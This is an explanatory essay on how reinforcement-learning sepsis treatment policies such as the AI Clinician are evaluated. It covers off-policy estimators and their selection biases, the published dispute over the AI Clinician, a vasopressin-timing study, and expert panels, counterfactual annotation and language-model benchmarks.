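Gottesman and colleagues compared four policies: their learned policy, the physicians' policy, random treatment, and never giving fluid or a vasopressor. According to one weighted estimator, the last seemed to be the best.

The only patients who match a never-treat policy are those whose physicians never saw a need for treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. The weights should correct for this selection effect by counting untreated patients in severe states many times over, but they can't if there are hardly any such patients.

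Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 20 are severely ill. Physicians leave half of the mildly ill untreated, and 38 of those 40 survive. They treat all the severely ill, and 12 of the 20 survive. If treatment makes no difference to the mildly ill, the physicians' overall survival rate is 88%. To evaluate a policy of never treating, weighted importance sampling gives each of the 40 untreated patients a weight of 2 and everybody else a weight of zero, so its estimate of survival is 76/80, or 95%. This estimate reflects only how mildly ill patients do, because no severely ill patient went untreated, so it doesn't show what would happen if nobody were treated.

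A low total weight is a warning sign. The weights should average about 1 across all patients, but here they add up to 80 for 100 people, because nobody represents the severely ill. The basic estimator divides by 100 and gives 76%, as if all 20 severely ill patients had died. That is also a guess, since none of them went without treatment.

### Filling the gaps with a model

Researchers can avoid the need for matching patients by predicting what would have happened. Model-based evaluation simulates patients under the new policy, using transition probabilities learned from the records. Fitted Q evaluation learns a function Q̂(s, a) that predicts the final result if a patient in state s receives treatment a and the new policy takes over afterwards. Doubly robust methods combine such predictions with importance sampling. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

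Q̂(s, π₁) + w × [R − Q̂(s, a)].

The first term is the predicted result under the new policy, and the second corrects that prediction using patients whose actual treatment matched the policy. The correction averages zero if the predictions are right, and it removes their errors if the weights on the matching patients are right. When few patients match, there is little data for the correction, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's predictions.

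Gottesman and colleagues found that the model in their experiment was far too optimistic about the learned policy. They discounted later rewards by 5% per window, so after 13 windows survival is worth 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51, and death about −51. With 21% of patients dying, the physicians' policy should score about 30, and it did. The model gave the learned policy about 70. If every patient survived and stayed the usual time, the score would be only about 51. A score of 70 would also require them to leave intensive care in roughly half that time.

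Much of this optimism can come from favouring treatments that look good by chance, as in Gupta and colleagues' fluid study. Suppose all 25 treatments in a state lead to 80% survival, and each treatment's survival rate is estimated from 20 patients. By chance, the best-looking treatment will typically appear to have a survival rate of about 95%. An algorithm picks that treatment and makes the same kind of choice in every other state.

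The choice of estimator changed the conclusion. In 50 random splits of the data, the basic importance sampling methods gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted doubly robust method estimated that the learned policy would do better than the physicians, with a fairly narrow spread. With a weighted method without a model, the spread was wider and the advantage disappeared.

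### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known claim of benefit rests on weighted importance sampling. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported estimated values of 56.9 for the physicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's on the 79,073 admissions outside Boston. If a typical record ran for twelve more windows, these values would correspond to death rates of about 18% and 2%. The 18% is realistic, since the actual hospital death rate was 16.4%, but no trial of fluids or vasopressors has found anything close to 2%. The paper concluded more cautiously that even a small percentage reduction in mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year.

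A policy with one fixed treatment per state leaves few matching patients, so for the evaluation the team assumed that the AI Clinician follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 treatments. No record then has a weight of exactly zero, but most patients still have almost no influence on the estimate. If physicians gave the recommended treatment and another treatment equally often, a patient who received the recommended one counts about 2,400 times as much as a patient who received the other, after a single window.

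They also built 500 versions of the system and chose the one whose value had the highest lower confidence limit on held-out Boston patients. Picking the best of 500 favours versions that scored well by chance. Testing the chosen version at other hospitals was a good way to guard against this, but it doesn't address confounding, which affects those hospitals as well. The team also kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the clinician policy 500 times with different patient groupings. The AI policy's lower limit stayed above the physicians' upper limit in 66.4% of the runs, so the advantage was no longer clear in about a third of them.

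Jeter and colleagues noticed that, in the paper's own results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the physicians in most of the 500 versions. They took this as a sign that the evaluation was faulty. When the AI Clinician differs from the physicians on a very sick patient, they argued, that patient barely counts towards its score, while the physicians' score includes every death. An algorithm could thus do well "by just acting differently than the clinician in tough cases". They added that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so much of the evaluation concerned people who were relatively well. Their own version recommended no treatment for a patient with hours of low blood pressure, yet it also appeared to beat physicians, with a value of 40 against 15 to 20. That would mean a death rate of about 30% instead of 40%.

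In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients and so should not be compared with the others. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. If it did, they wrote, it would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends vasopressors more often than physicians gave them. In the test hospitals, patients received a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have received one 30% of the time under the AI policy.

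That reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that the AI Clinician did not turn into a never-treat policy, but the selection effect can occur without one. Any policy will look too good if the patients who match it are healthier than its weights can correct for, and a policy that recommends vasopressors could still match mostly short, uneventful stays. An effective sample size and a description of the matching patients would help show whether this happened, but neither the critique nor the reply provides them.

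The team trained the AI Clinician on transition probabilities and used importance sampling only afterwards, to choose between versions and estimate their value. The critics therefore went too far in suggesting that importance sampling had taught the system to avoid treating patients who were likely to die.

Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fitted the data. The reply describes a simulation of 2.5 million patients, treated as physicians had treated the real ones. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of real patients, and the average length of their records also matched almost exactly. This is a reasonable check on how well the model represents past practice, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for when treatment changes. A model could reproduce the overall death rate and still be wrong about which treatments improve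 survival.

The two groups also disagreed about the goal. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the algorithm for restoring blood pressure, so that it would learn when patients need a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues preferred to reward survival alone, because treatments that improve short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. They cited the ventilator trial, among others. This risk is a good reason to judge a policy by deaths, though doing so makes individual decisions harder to evaluate.

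### When to start vasopressin

A narrower question makes the evaluation easier. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues studied patients in septic shock who were already on noradrenaline. Physicians often add a second vasopressor, the hormone vasopressin, when noradrenaline isn't raising blood pressure enough, but no trial has established the best time to start it. The algorithm only had to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, rather than choose among 25 treatments.

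The researchers trained the algorithm on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and held back another 628. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals, following each for up to 120 hours. The learned rule would have used vasopressin far more widely than the physicians in those hospitals did:

| | Physicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
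| Median time from the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Where both the rule and the physicians started vasopressin, they chose the same hour for only 14% of patients.

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule by 31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. These points can't be converted directly into lives saved, because the reward combined deaths with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and noradrenaline dose. In the 628 held-back Californian patients, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

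In a second analysis, the researchers considered only deaths. For each hour, they recorded whether the physicians' action matched the rule, then compared the odds of death after adjusting for the recorded differences between patients. The odds were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients in the outside hospitals died. If the ratio applied to their odds of dying over the whole stay, the death rate would fall to about 36%, so the 19% reduction in odds would mean about 12% fewer deaths.

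Even that is more than one would expect from trials. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) used the study in *ABC'S of AI* as a worked example for clinicians learning to read such research. They cite pooled trials in which vasopressin-type drugs multiplied the risk of death by 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. They also acknowledge that some evidence, including a later analysis of a large vasopressin trial, suggests that timing and the choice of patient matter.

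Confounding could account for the gap. Two patients may have the same readings at hour four even though surgeons have drained one patient's abscess and haven't yet found the other's. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that the data did not include the source of infection or when physicians brought it under control. Murray and colleagues add that antibiotics, culture results and other vasopressors were also missing. Decisions to limit treatment, like the one for the 84-year-old man, could also confound the comparison.

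Differences in how ill patients were can also look like effects of when treatment started. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes research in which patients who started vasopressin at higher noradrenaline doses or lactate levels were more likely to die, and attributes this to how ill they already were.

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be. This measure, the E-value, is

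E = r + √(r × (r − 1)),

where r is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, r is roughly the square root of the odds ratio. Here that gives √(1/0.81) = 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46, the figure in the paper. A missing factor that made both departure from the rule and death 1.46 times as likely could explain the whole association. At the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, the same calculation gives about 1.27. An undrained abscess or an ineffective antibiotic could plausibly raise the risk of death by that much, though it would also have to influence whether physicians followed the rule.

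The researchers ran two further tests that should have found no association, and neither did. The first checked whether matching the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. This can reveal some errors in the analysis, but it is a weak test for confounding, because a confounder such as an undrained abscess can raise the risk of death without making death more likely in odd-numbered hours. The second examined a rule of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, and the odds ratio for death was 1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30. So if the learned rule does help, the benefit probably doesn't come from starting vasopressin early in everyone.

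Other choices in the analysis mattered more. The association with deaths was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour windows instead of one-hour windows, weighted every part of the reward equally, or discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per window instead of 0.99.

The reward may have favoured vasopressin. According to Murray and colleagues, it subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for a reduction in noradrenaline. They warn that small repeated rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for death. In trials, vasopressin let physicians lower the noradrenaline dose, so starting it early could raise the score even if no additional patient survived. Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules used for comparison. One started vasopressin only when noradrenaline exceeded 0.70, although a threshold of 0.25 would have been closer to current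 guidance, so doing better than that rule doesn't show that clinicians need an algorithm.

In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. It does give trial investigators a specific idea to test. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial that compares starting vasopressin when the noradrenaline-equivalent dose reaches 0.1 with starting it at 0.4. The learned rule's median of 0.20 lies between those thresholds, but neither arm follows the rule.

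### A trial on simulated patients

Nobody knows the true value of a sepsis policy, so it is hard to say how wrong these estimates are. In a simulator, researchers can run a policy and measure its value. Frost and colleagues did this for insulin to test how fixed time windows affect an algorithm and the estimate of its value. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies. Of the 50 studies in their review, 43 had used data in regular time windows.

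One study began with real records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. When staff raised the insulin in response to high glucose, they typically did so 14 minutes later. Researchers who divide records into four-hour windows often pair each treatment with the readings from the previous window, so that the treatment's effects aren't mistaken for the patient's condition beforehand. For example, a patient's glucose might reach 14 mmol/L at 13:00, and a nurse might raise the insulin at 13:14. If both fall in the same window, the increase seems to follow the morning's normal glucose, and the high reading seems to follow the increase. This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs.

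In the simulated trial, an algorithm of moderate skill acted as the clinician and made decisions at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Frost and colleagues trained three kinds of algorithm on the resulting records, first with the original timing and then with the data in regular steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours. They then tested each one on new virtual patients. Those trained on four-hour steps all did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing.

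The retrospective estimates did not reveal the problem. Fitted Q evaluation on the windowed data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved, but its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timing. The simulated clinician had no bedside impressions to act on, so hidden confounding is an unlikely cause of the error. A sepsis study with four-hour windows could have both hidden confounding and the error from windowing.

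The size of the error may differ in sepsis. The virtual patients were simpler than real ones, and the intervals between decisions were random, whereas real clinicians return sooner to a patient who is deteriorating. Frost and colleagues also did not test an algorithm that, like the AI Clinician, learns explicit transition probabilities. Still, the trial shows that a policy can be worse than the practice it learned from even when a standard method estimates a large improvement.

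### Checks that make an estimate worth reading

A useful estimate is reported with its effective sample size, the distribution of the weights and a description of the patients who receive them. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that resemble current practice and spread their recommendations over several treatments. They also want clinicians to examine the work at every stage, from the patient states to the cases where the policy differs from physicians' decisions.

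Researchers should test their evaluation method on bad policies, such as never treating anyone or choosing treatments at random. If the method rates these highly, its rating of the learned policy is weak evidence. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, in which random policies sometimes beat the learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with other time windows, rewards and starting points. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* found that each of these, and the choice of patient variables, can substantially change what a sepsis algorithm recommends.

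Comparing two estimators can expose a problem that neither would show alone. The stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, required fitted Q evaluation and a weighted doubly robust method to agree within 0.02 on the value of a policy. With the ordinary reward they differed by 0.055, even with the weights capped at 10. With a reward adjusted for confounding, they differed by 0.007 and the policy passed. But the two methods can also agree when both are wrong. The doubly robust method starts from the predictions of fitted Q evaluation, so if few patients have much weight, the two estimates will tend to agree whether or not those predictions are right. Both methods also rely on the same recorded variables, so a missing variable can bias both estimates in the same direction.

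Researchers could also try their method on a question that a trial has already answered. Tight blood sugar control, which the NICE-SUGAR trial found harmful, is a good candidate because it was common in the years that MIMIC-III covers. If the method's estimate from those records was that tight control saved many lives, nobody should trust its estimates for fluids. A correct estimate would be encouraging, though doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing an insulin dose may differ from their unrecorded reasons for giving fluids.

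## What can expert panels and blinded judges establish?

Clinicians can judge a dose that almost nobody in the records received, so their opinions can help when there are too few matching patients. Researchers have asked them to guess whether a plan came from a machine, define dangerous decisions in advance, estimate what an untried dose would have done, and set the correct answers for tests of language models. Most of these designs rely on what clinicians believe or do, and earlier trials of ventilator settings and blood sugar control showed that both can be wrong.

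### Guessing who wrote the plan

In a Clinician Turing Test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, clinicians read a treatment plan and guess whether a machine or a colleague produced it. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), a protocol in BMJ Open, describes such a test for the AI ventilator assistant (AVA). AVA recommends treatment for patients on a ventilator who have both sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid.

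The investigators planned to recruit 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals and show each of them nine vignettes based on real patients. Each vignette comes with either AVA's plan or the one the patient's own team carried out, chosen at random for each clinician. The clinicians guess the plan's source, state how confident they are, and rate the plan's safety and appropriateness.

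The main result is how often clinicians guess correctly, and AVA does best if they are right about half the time. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, because a small study may miss a real difference. The protocol therefore uses an equivalence test, in which investigators choose a margin beforehand and require the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. With a margin of ten percentage points, for example, the interval would have to lie between 40% and 60%. The full study would produce 3,150 guesses. If these were independent and 52% were correct, the interval would run from about 50% to 54%, and AVA would pass. The real interval would be wider because each clinician makes several guesses, and the planned analysis allows for this.

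Investigators at the University of Pennsylvania expected results in 2026 from *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support for Sepsis and ARDS*. The registry details on Syfrah (2025), a trial-tracking website, give a start date of 5 December 2025 and a planned finish of 1 May 2026. The study was still enrolling at the last update, in February, and the record contains no results. The registry entry also lists four vignettes from each source, eight in all, rather than nine.

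A system that copied physicians perfectly would pass the test whatever happened to the patients, although according to the protocol, plans that clinicians can't tell from physicians' own would give a "strong preclinical signal of safety and appropriateness". If researchers had run the test in 1995 on patients with injured lungs, judges could not have distinguished a system that recommended the traditional breaths of 12 mL per kilogram from the physicians, and they would probably have rated its plans as safe. A system that recommended 6 mL in every vignette would have failed because the judges would have recognised it. Yet fewer patients died with the smaller breaths in the later trial.

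Judges can also recognize a machine's plan from trivial details. Physicians tend to order fluid in round volumes such as 500 mL, whereas the AI Clinician reports the median of a dose band, which might be 110 mL. A judge who noticed the unusual volume could guess the source without considering whether the dose was appropriate.

AVA could also pass the test despite recommending a dangerous plan. Suppose clinicians can only guess whether a plan is AVA's in eight of the nine vignettes, but in the ninth they always recognise AVA's plan because it is absurd. If they still guess when they see the human plan for that patient, they will be right 75% of the time on that vignette and about 53% overall, well within a ten-point margin. The safety ratings might reveal the problem if the investigators report them for each vignette.

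Asking reviewers to judge a plan's quality instead of guessing its source avoids some of these difficulties. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the clinician who had seen the patient, without knowing which. They marked every item they disagreed with and every item they thought was missing. The investigators treated two sources as equivalent if the average difference was no more than one mark per visit. Under this design, a better plan can receive fewer marks even if every reviewer recognises its source, as long as they also think it is better.

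### Dangerous decisions defined in advance

Nine vignettes can't reveal much about rare errors. If one recommendation in 50 were dangerous, nine randomly chosen cases would include no dangerous recommendations 83% of the time. Researchers can check far more decisions if experts first write down what counts as dangerous and a program then searches a database for matching decisions.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included some of the system's developers, defined four hazards from expert opinion and the literature, then counted how often physicians and the algorithm chose each one across 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. In the table, central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

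| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often physicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less and central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
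| Mean arterial pressure of at least 75 mmHg, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of at least 15 mmHg | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The AI Clinician made fewer dangerous choices than physicians in three of the four situations. The difference was not statistically significant for withholding fluid from patients with low central venous pressure. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision. They report 21,489 such decisions by physicians, 20,079 by the original system and 18,929 by the retrained one. They describe the two systems' totals as reductions of 6% and 12% from the physicians' total.

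However, the physicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Counting some decisions under two hazards could explain the difference, but such a round number looks more like an arithmetic error. If 22,489 is the correct total, the reductions are about 11% and 16%.

The advantage of this design is that it tests physicians too, so an algorithm can do well without resembling them. But some of the physicians' "dangerous" decisions were probably deliberate. When physicians left low blood pressure untreated, the patients tended to be less ill otherwise, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have chosen to tolerate it. Physicians may also raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited but acknowledge that some dying patients remained. All of these cases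 make physicians look worse compared with the machine.

An algorithm can also score perfectly and still recommend poor treatment. A rule that gave every patient 50 mL of fluid an hour and a small dose of noradrenaline would never commit the four errors, even though it would give a vasopressor to people with high blood pressure. The test applies only where a patient's condition met one of the four descriptions, which was at most 16% of the decision points. It can't show whether the recorded or the recommended dose was better for the woman with pneumonia, because her blood pressure of 61 mmHg falls outside all four.

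The retrained system still made 18,929 dangerous recommendations because a penalty lowers a choice's value without ruling it out. A filter that blocked the four combinations would have reduced the count to zero. Festor and colleagues also estimated that retraining lowered the policy's value only slightly, from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for physicians. If survival scored 100 and death scored minus 100, as in the original AI Clinician, 99.5 would mean that nearly all patients survive under the original policy, and 0 would mean that about half die under physicians, so the estimates can't be taken at face value.

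A list of hazards also depends on when experts write it. After the Leuven trial of tight glucose control, a panel could reasonably have listed an untreated glucose of 150 mg/dL as dangerous. The NICE-SUGAR trial later found that more patients died when physicians aimed for lower levels.

### Estimating what an untried treatment would have done

Even when a recommended dose is not an obvious error, the patient might not have done better on it. In counterfactual annotation, clinicians estimate how a patient in the records would have fared on a treatment the patient did not receive. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) showed how to include these estimates in an off-policy evaluation.

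Adding each expert estimate to the data as an extra patient gives the wrong answer. Suppose two patients both received fluid. One is mildly ill and would survive on any treatment, and the other is severely ill and would die on any treatment, so survival is 50% under every policy. An expert correctly judges that the mildly ill patient would also have survived on noradrenaline. If researchers enter this judgment as a third patient, the estimated survival rises to 67%, because the data now contain two mildly ill patients and only one severely ill patient.

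Tang and Wiens avoid this error by dividing each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the experts' estimates. For a single decision, if experts have covered every alternative and all treatments share the weight equally, a patient contributes

π₁(a | s) × R + Σ π₁(b | s) × g(b).

As before, π₁ is the new policy, a is the treatment the patient received and R is the outcome. The sum covers every other treatment b, and g(b) is the experts' estimate of the outcome under b. Suppose the woman with pneumonia survives (R = 1) after treatment mainly with fluid, and experts estimate that she would have had an 85% chance of survival if treated mainly with noradrenaline. If the new policy chooses noradrenaline 80% of the time, she contributes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88. If it always chooses noradrenaline, she contributes 0.85, whereas ordinary importance sampling would give her zero weight.

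In a sepsis simulator with known true values, perfect annotations reduced the typical error of the estimate from 0.113 to 0.013 and raised the effective sample size from 77 to 994 out of 1,000. With real patients, a large effective sample size could be very misleading. In an evaluation of the policy that always chooses noradrenaline, much of the sample would consist of expert opinions, because every patient who received mainly fluid would contribute an opinion and no outcome of their own.

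If the experts are wrong by an average of e(a) about treatment a, the equal-weight estimate is wrong by

Σ π₁(a | s) × (1 − π₀(a | s)) × e(a), averaged over patient states,

where π₀ is the clinician policy. Suppose the new policy always gives a treatment that physicians chose 15% of the time, and experts overestimate survival on it by ten percentage points. The estimate will then be 8.5 points too high. Experts' errors matter most for rare treatments, which are also the ones for which researchers most need their help. In CLASSIC and CLOVERS, the death rates under different fluid strategies were less than one point apart, so even a small shared error among the experts could reverse a comparison.

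The task becomes much harder over a whole stay, because the expert has to imagine both a different dose now and the new policy's choices in every later window. When the simulated annotations assumed usual care in those later windows, the error was 0.070, which a correction reduced to 0.028. Annotating every alternative is also unrealistic. With 25 possible treatments and 13 windows per patient, the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study would need about 1.2 million estimates.

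*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) limits the damage from experts' errors by using their annotations only in the predictions of the doubly robust method, and not in the correction, which is based on the outcomes of patients who received the recommended treatment. Suppose experts predict 90% survival on a treatment and the true figure is 80%. If physicians gave it to 15% of patients, each of those patients has a weight of 1/0.15. Their outcomes then lower the estimate by 0.15 × (1/0.15) × 10 = 10 points, to the right answer. The correction works on average if researchers know the clinician policy and physicians sometimes gave every treatment that the new policy uses. When few patients received the treatment, the correction can still be far off in any one dataset.

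When the records are confounded, this protection can make an estimate worse. In the earlier example where restricting fluid had no effect on survival, importance sampling estimated 87.5% instead of the true 80%. If experts correctly predicted 80%, the doubly robust correction would add 7.5 points and return the estimate to 87.5%. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they trust the experts or the records more, and they can't use either method to make that decision.

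Because experts' time is expensive, some researchers have tried language models as annotators. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to predict patients' potassium or sodium levels after a different dose. All five models are now old, and the patients were outside intensive care. The annotations improved estimates of a new policy's performance most when the policy differed substantially from recorded practice, and the benefit levelled off as more annotations were added. Potassium a few hours after a dose is much easier to predict than survival 90 days after sepsis, and researchers could check the models' predictions for doses that patients had actually received.

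*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for single decisions, adding more annotations can make an estimate worse. Suppose survival on some treatment is 80%, physicians gave it 15% of the time, and the data used for prediction contain 20 patients who received it. If annotations vary as much as real outcomes, the paper's formula for one treatment considered alone implies that a first annotation helps even if the annotator is typically wrong by up to 38 percentage points. But a very large number of annotations would be worse than none if that error exceeded about eight points, because they would outweigh the 20 real outcomes.

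Their method for choosing which annotations to buy reduced the mean squared error by about 21% in a simulated clinical problem and 11% in a simulated educational one. It requires a pilot study of each annotator's errors, which is difficult in sepsis because nobody knows the correct answers. Where experts can supply good answers, language models' answers are worth checking against theirs. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026), which used case notes from outreach to homeless people, language models consistently recorded less progress than human experts did.

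### Reading the most surprising cases

Clinicians can also help by examining cases where an algorithm's advice looks strange. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions. They looked for recommended treatments much more aggressive than usual practice and for patients who had died although the model predicted survival. For each selected case, they simulated the model's predicted course and compared it with the patient's full medical notes.

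One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her physicians were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. Physicians most often gave patients in her state 30 mL of fluid in four hours and no vasopressor. The algorithm recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13. Only six patients in her state in the training data had received that treatment. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual one. If both treatments had the same survival rate, there would still be about a 60% chance of all six surviving. The AI Clinician's rule excluded treatments seen fewer than five times, so this one narrowly qualified.

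The other patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his physicians agreed to stop aggressive treatment. All five simulations predicted he would be alive at 90 days on restricted fluid and vasopressors. The cancer was in his notes but not in the model's data, so a reviewer who saw only that data might have found the prediction plausible.

These cases helped Ji and colleagues find errors that affected the whole system. In the real training records, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end of 4.9% of the stays that ended in survival and discharge, compared with 52.8% in simulations of the algorithm's policy. One likely cause was that the data processing cut long stays off after 20 windows and recorded the patient's eventual outcome at that point, as if the patient had left intensive care. A model trained on such records can predict that a critically ill patient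 will go home within hours.

Komorowski and colleagues defended their model partly by showing that simulated and real records had almost the same average length. Ji and colleagues point out that the averages can be similar even if the model simulates too many short stays. In their version of the model, short stays were more common in the simulated records than in the real ones, even when simulated patients received the treatments that physicians usually gave.

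Trajectory inspection is good at finding faults, but it can't show how common they are, because researchers choose cases that look odd. It also can't show that the remaining advice is sound. Tang and Wiens warn that this kind of review is open to confirmation bias. A surprising recommendation may occasionally be right; ventilator breaths of 6 mL per kilogram would have surprised a reviewer in 1995. In Ji and colleagues' cases, the small numbers and implausible discharges are stronger evidence against the model than the clinicians' surprise.

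### Language models and the answer key

Language models can propose a complete plan from a written case, and researchers often score that plan against a guideline. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models and Human Specialists* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4 and Google Gemini with ten emergency physicians and ten anaesthetists on 25 sepsis vignettes. ChatGPT-4 followed 94.2% of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's first-hour bundle, the specialists 91.5% and Gemini 89.7%. A majority vote that included the models reached 95.8%.

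The bundle has five elements, such as measuring lactate and giving antibiotics, so 25 cases allow at most 125 checks. The gap between ChatGPT-4 and the specialists would amount to three or four checks. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, and current models might well do better, but a perfect score would still show only that a model knows the guideline. The woman with pneumonia has already received the initial fluid dose that the guideline specifies, so a plan to give her 700 mL and a plan to give her 110 mL could both get full marks.

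The same study included 20 cases on disturbances of the blood's acidity, which have clearer answers. When a case combined several disturbances, specialists were right 75.5% of the time, ChatGPT-4 68.5% and Gemini 65.3%. Scoring answers against guidelines also suits emergencies with an agreed sequence of steps. The review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes an early test in which ChatGPT's median accuracy was 69% for a simulated cardiac arrest and 42% for a dangerously slow heartbeat.

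Other researchers score language models against what physicians did. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with physicians' discharge decisions. One test in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) covered 2,000 patients, half of whom started a continuous vasopressor. An answer counted as correct if it matched whether clinicians started one within the next 24 hours. A model that correctly identified a patient's need for the drug would therefore be marked wrong if the clinicians had missed it.

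*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) instead uses off-policy evaluation to assess doses proposed by a language model, on the usual grid of 25 combinations. This method accounts for survival or other outcomes, but it brings back confounding and the shortage of matching patients. The main test set has 500 patients.

*RealICU* (2026), a benchmark built from 94 real intensive care stays, is the strongest recent attempt to avoid copying physicians. Physicians who knew what happened later labelled 930 time windows with the patient's status, acute problems, recommended actions and unsafe "red flag" actions. The researchers tested agents built on leading language models against these labels. A language model calibrated on the physicians' consensus extended the labels to 11,862 windows.

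Hindsight can improve a diagnostic label, because a scan on day three may reveal an abscess that was already there on day one. It helps less with judging a dose, because nobody observes what would have happened with a different dose. Physicians who know that a patient died may also judge an earlier decision more harshly than they would have at the time. The benchmark therefore provides better evidence of whether an agent recognises a problem than of whether its proposed treatment is best. In the larger set, an agent may also score well because it makes the same mistakes as the language model that produced the labels.

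### Designing the panel

Judges should not know where a plan came from, and the plans should look alike. Researchers can write the machine's and the physicians' doses in the same units, round them in the same way and remove explanations that only one side supplies. Including some deliberately poor plans also helps, because if the judges rate these as highly as the others, their approval of the machine is weak evidence.

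People may behave differently when they know they are being compared with a machine. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* uses 100 cases from a Croatian hospital to test whether the hospital's cancer team made different decisions when it knew about the comparison. Independent oncologists graded the team's recommendations and those from GPT-5-Thinking and DeepSeek. Recorded intensive care decisions don't have this problem, but decisions that physicians make for a study could.

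For judgments about dosing, the vignette should stop at the moment of the decision. Most patients on the worse ventilator setting survived, so judges who knew the outcomes would have seen many cases in which the wrong treatment appeared to succeed. Researchers who also want to learn how much the outcome changes judges' minds can reveal it after the judges have committed to a rating.

Judges and algorithms should start with the same information. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) gave three consultants patient data similar to what the models used and asked them to choose doses for ten patients and give a range to show their uncertainty. The recorded vasopressor dose fell within a consultant's range 70% of the time, compared with 47% for the AI Clinician and 64% for a newer model. For fluids, the recorded dose fell within range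 least often, at 58%, compared with 62% for the AI Clinician and 64% for the newer model.

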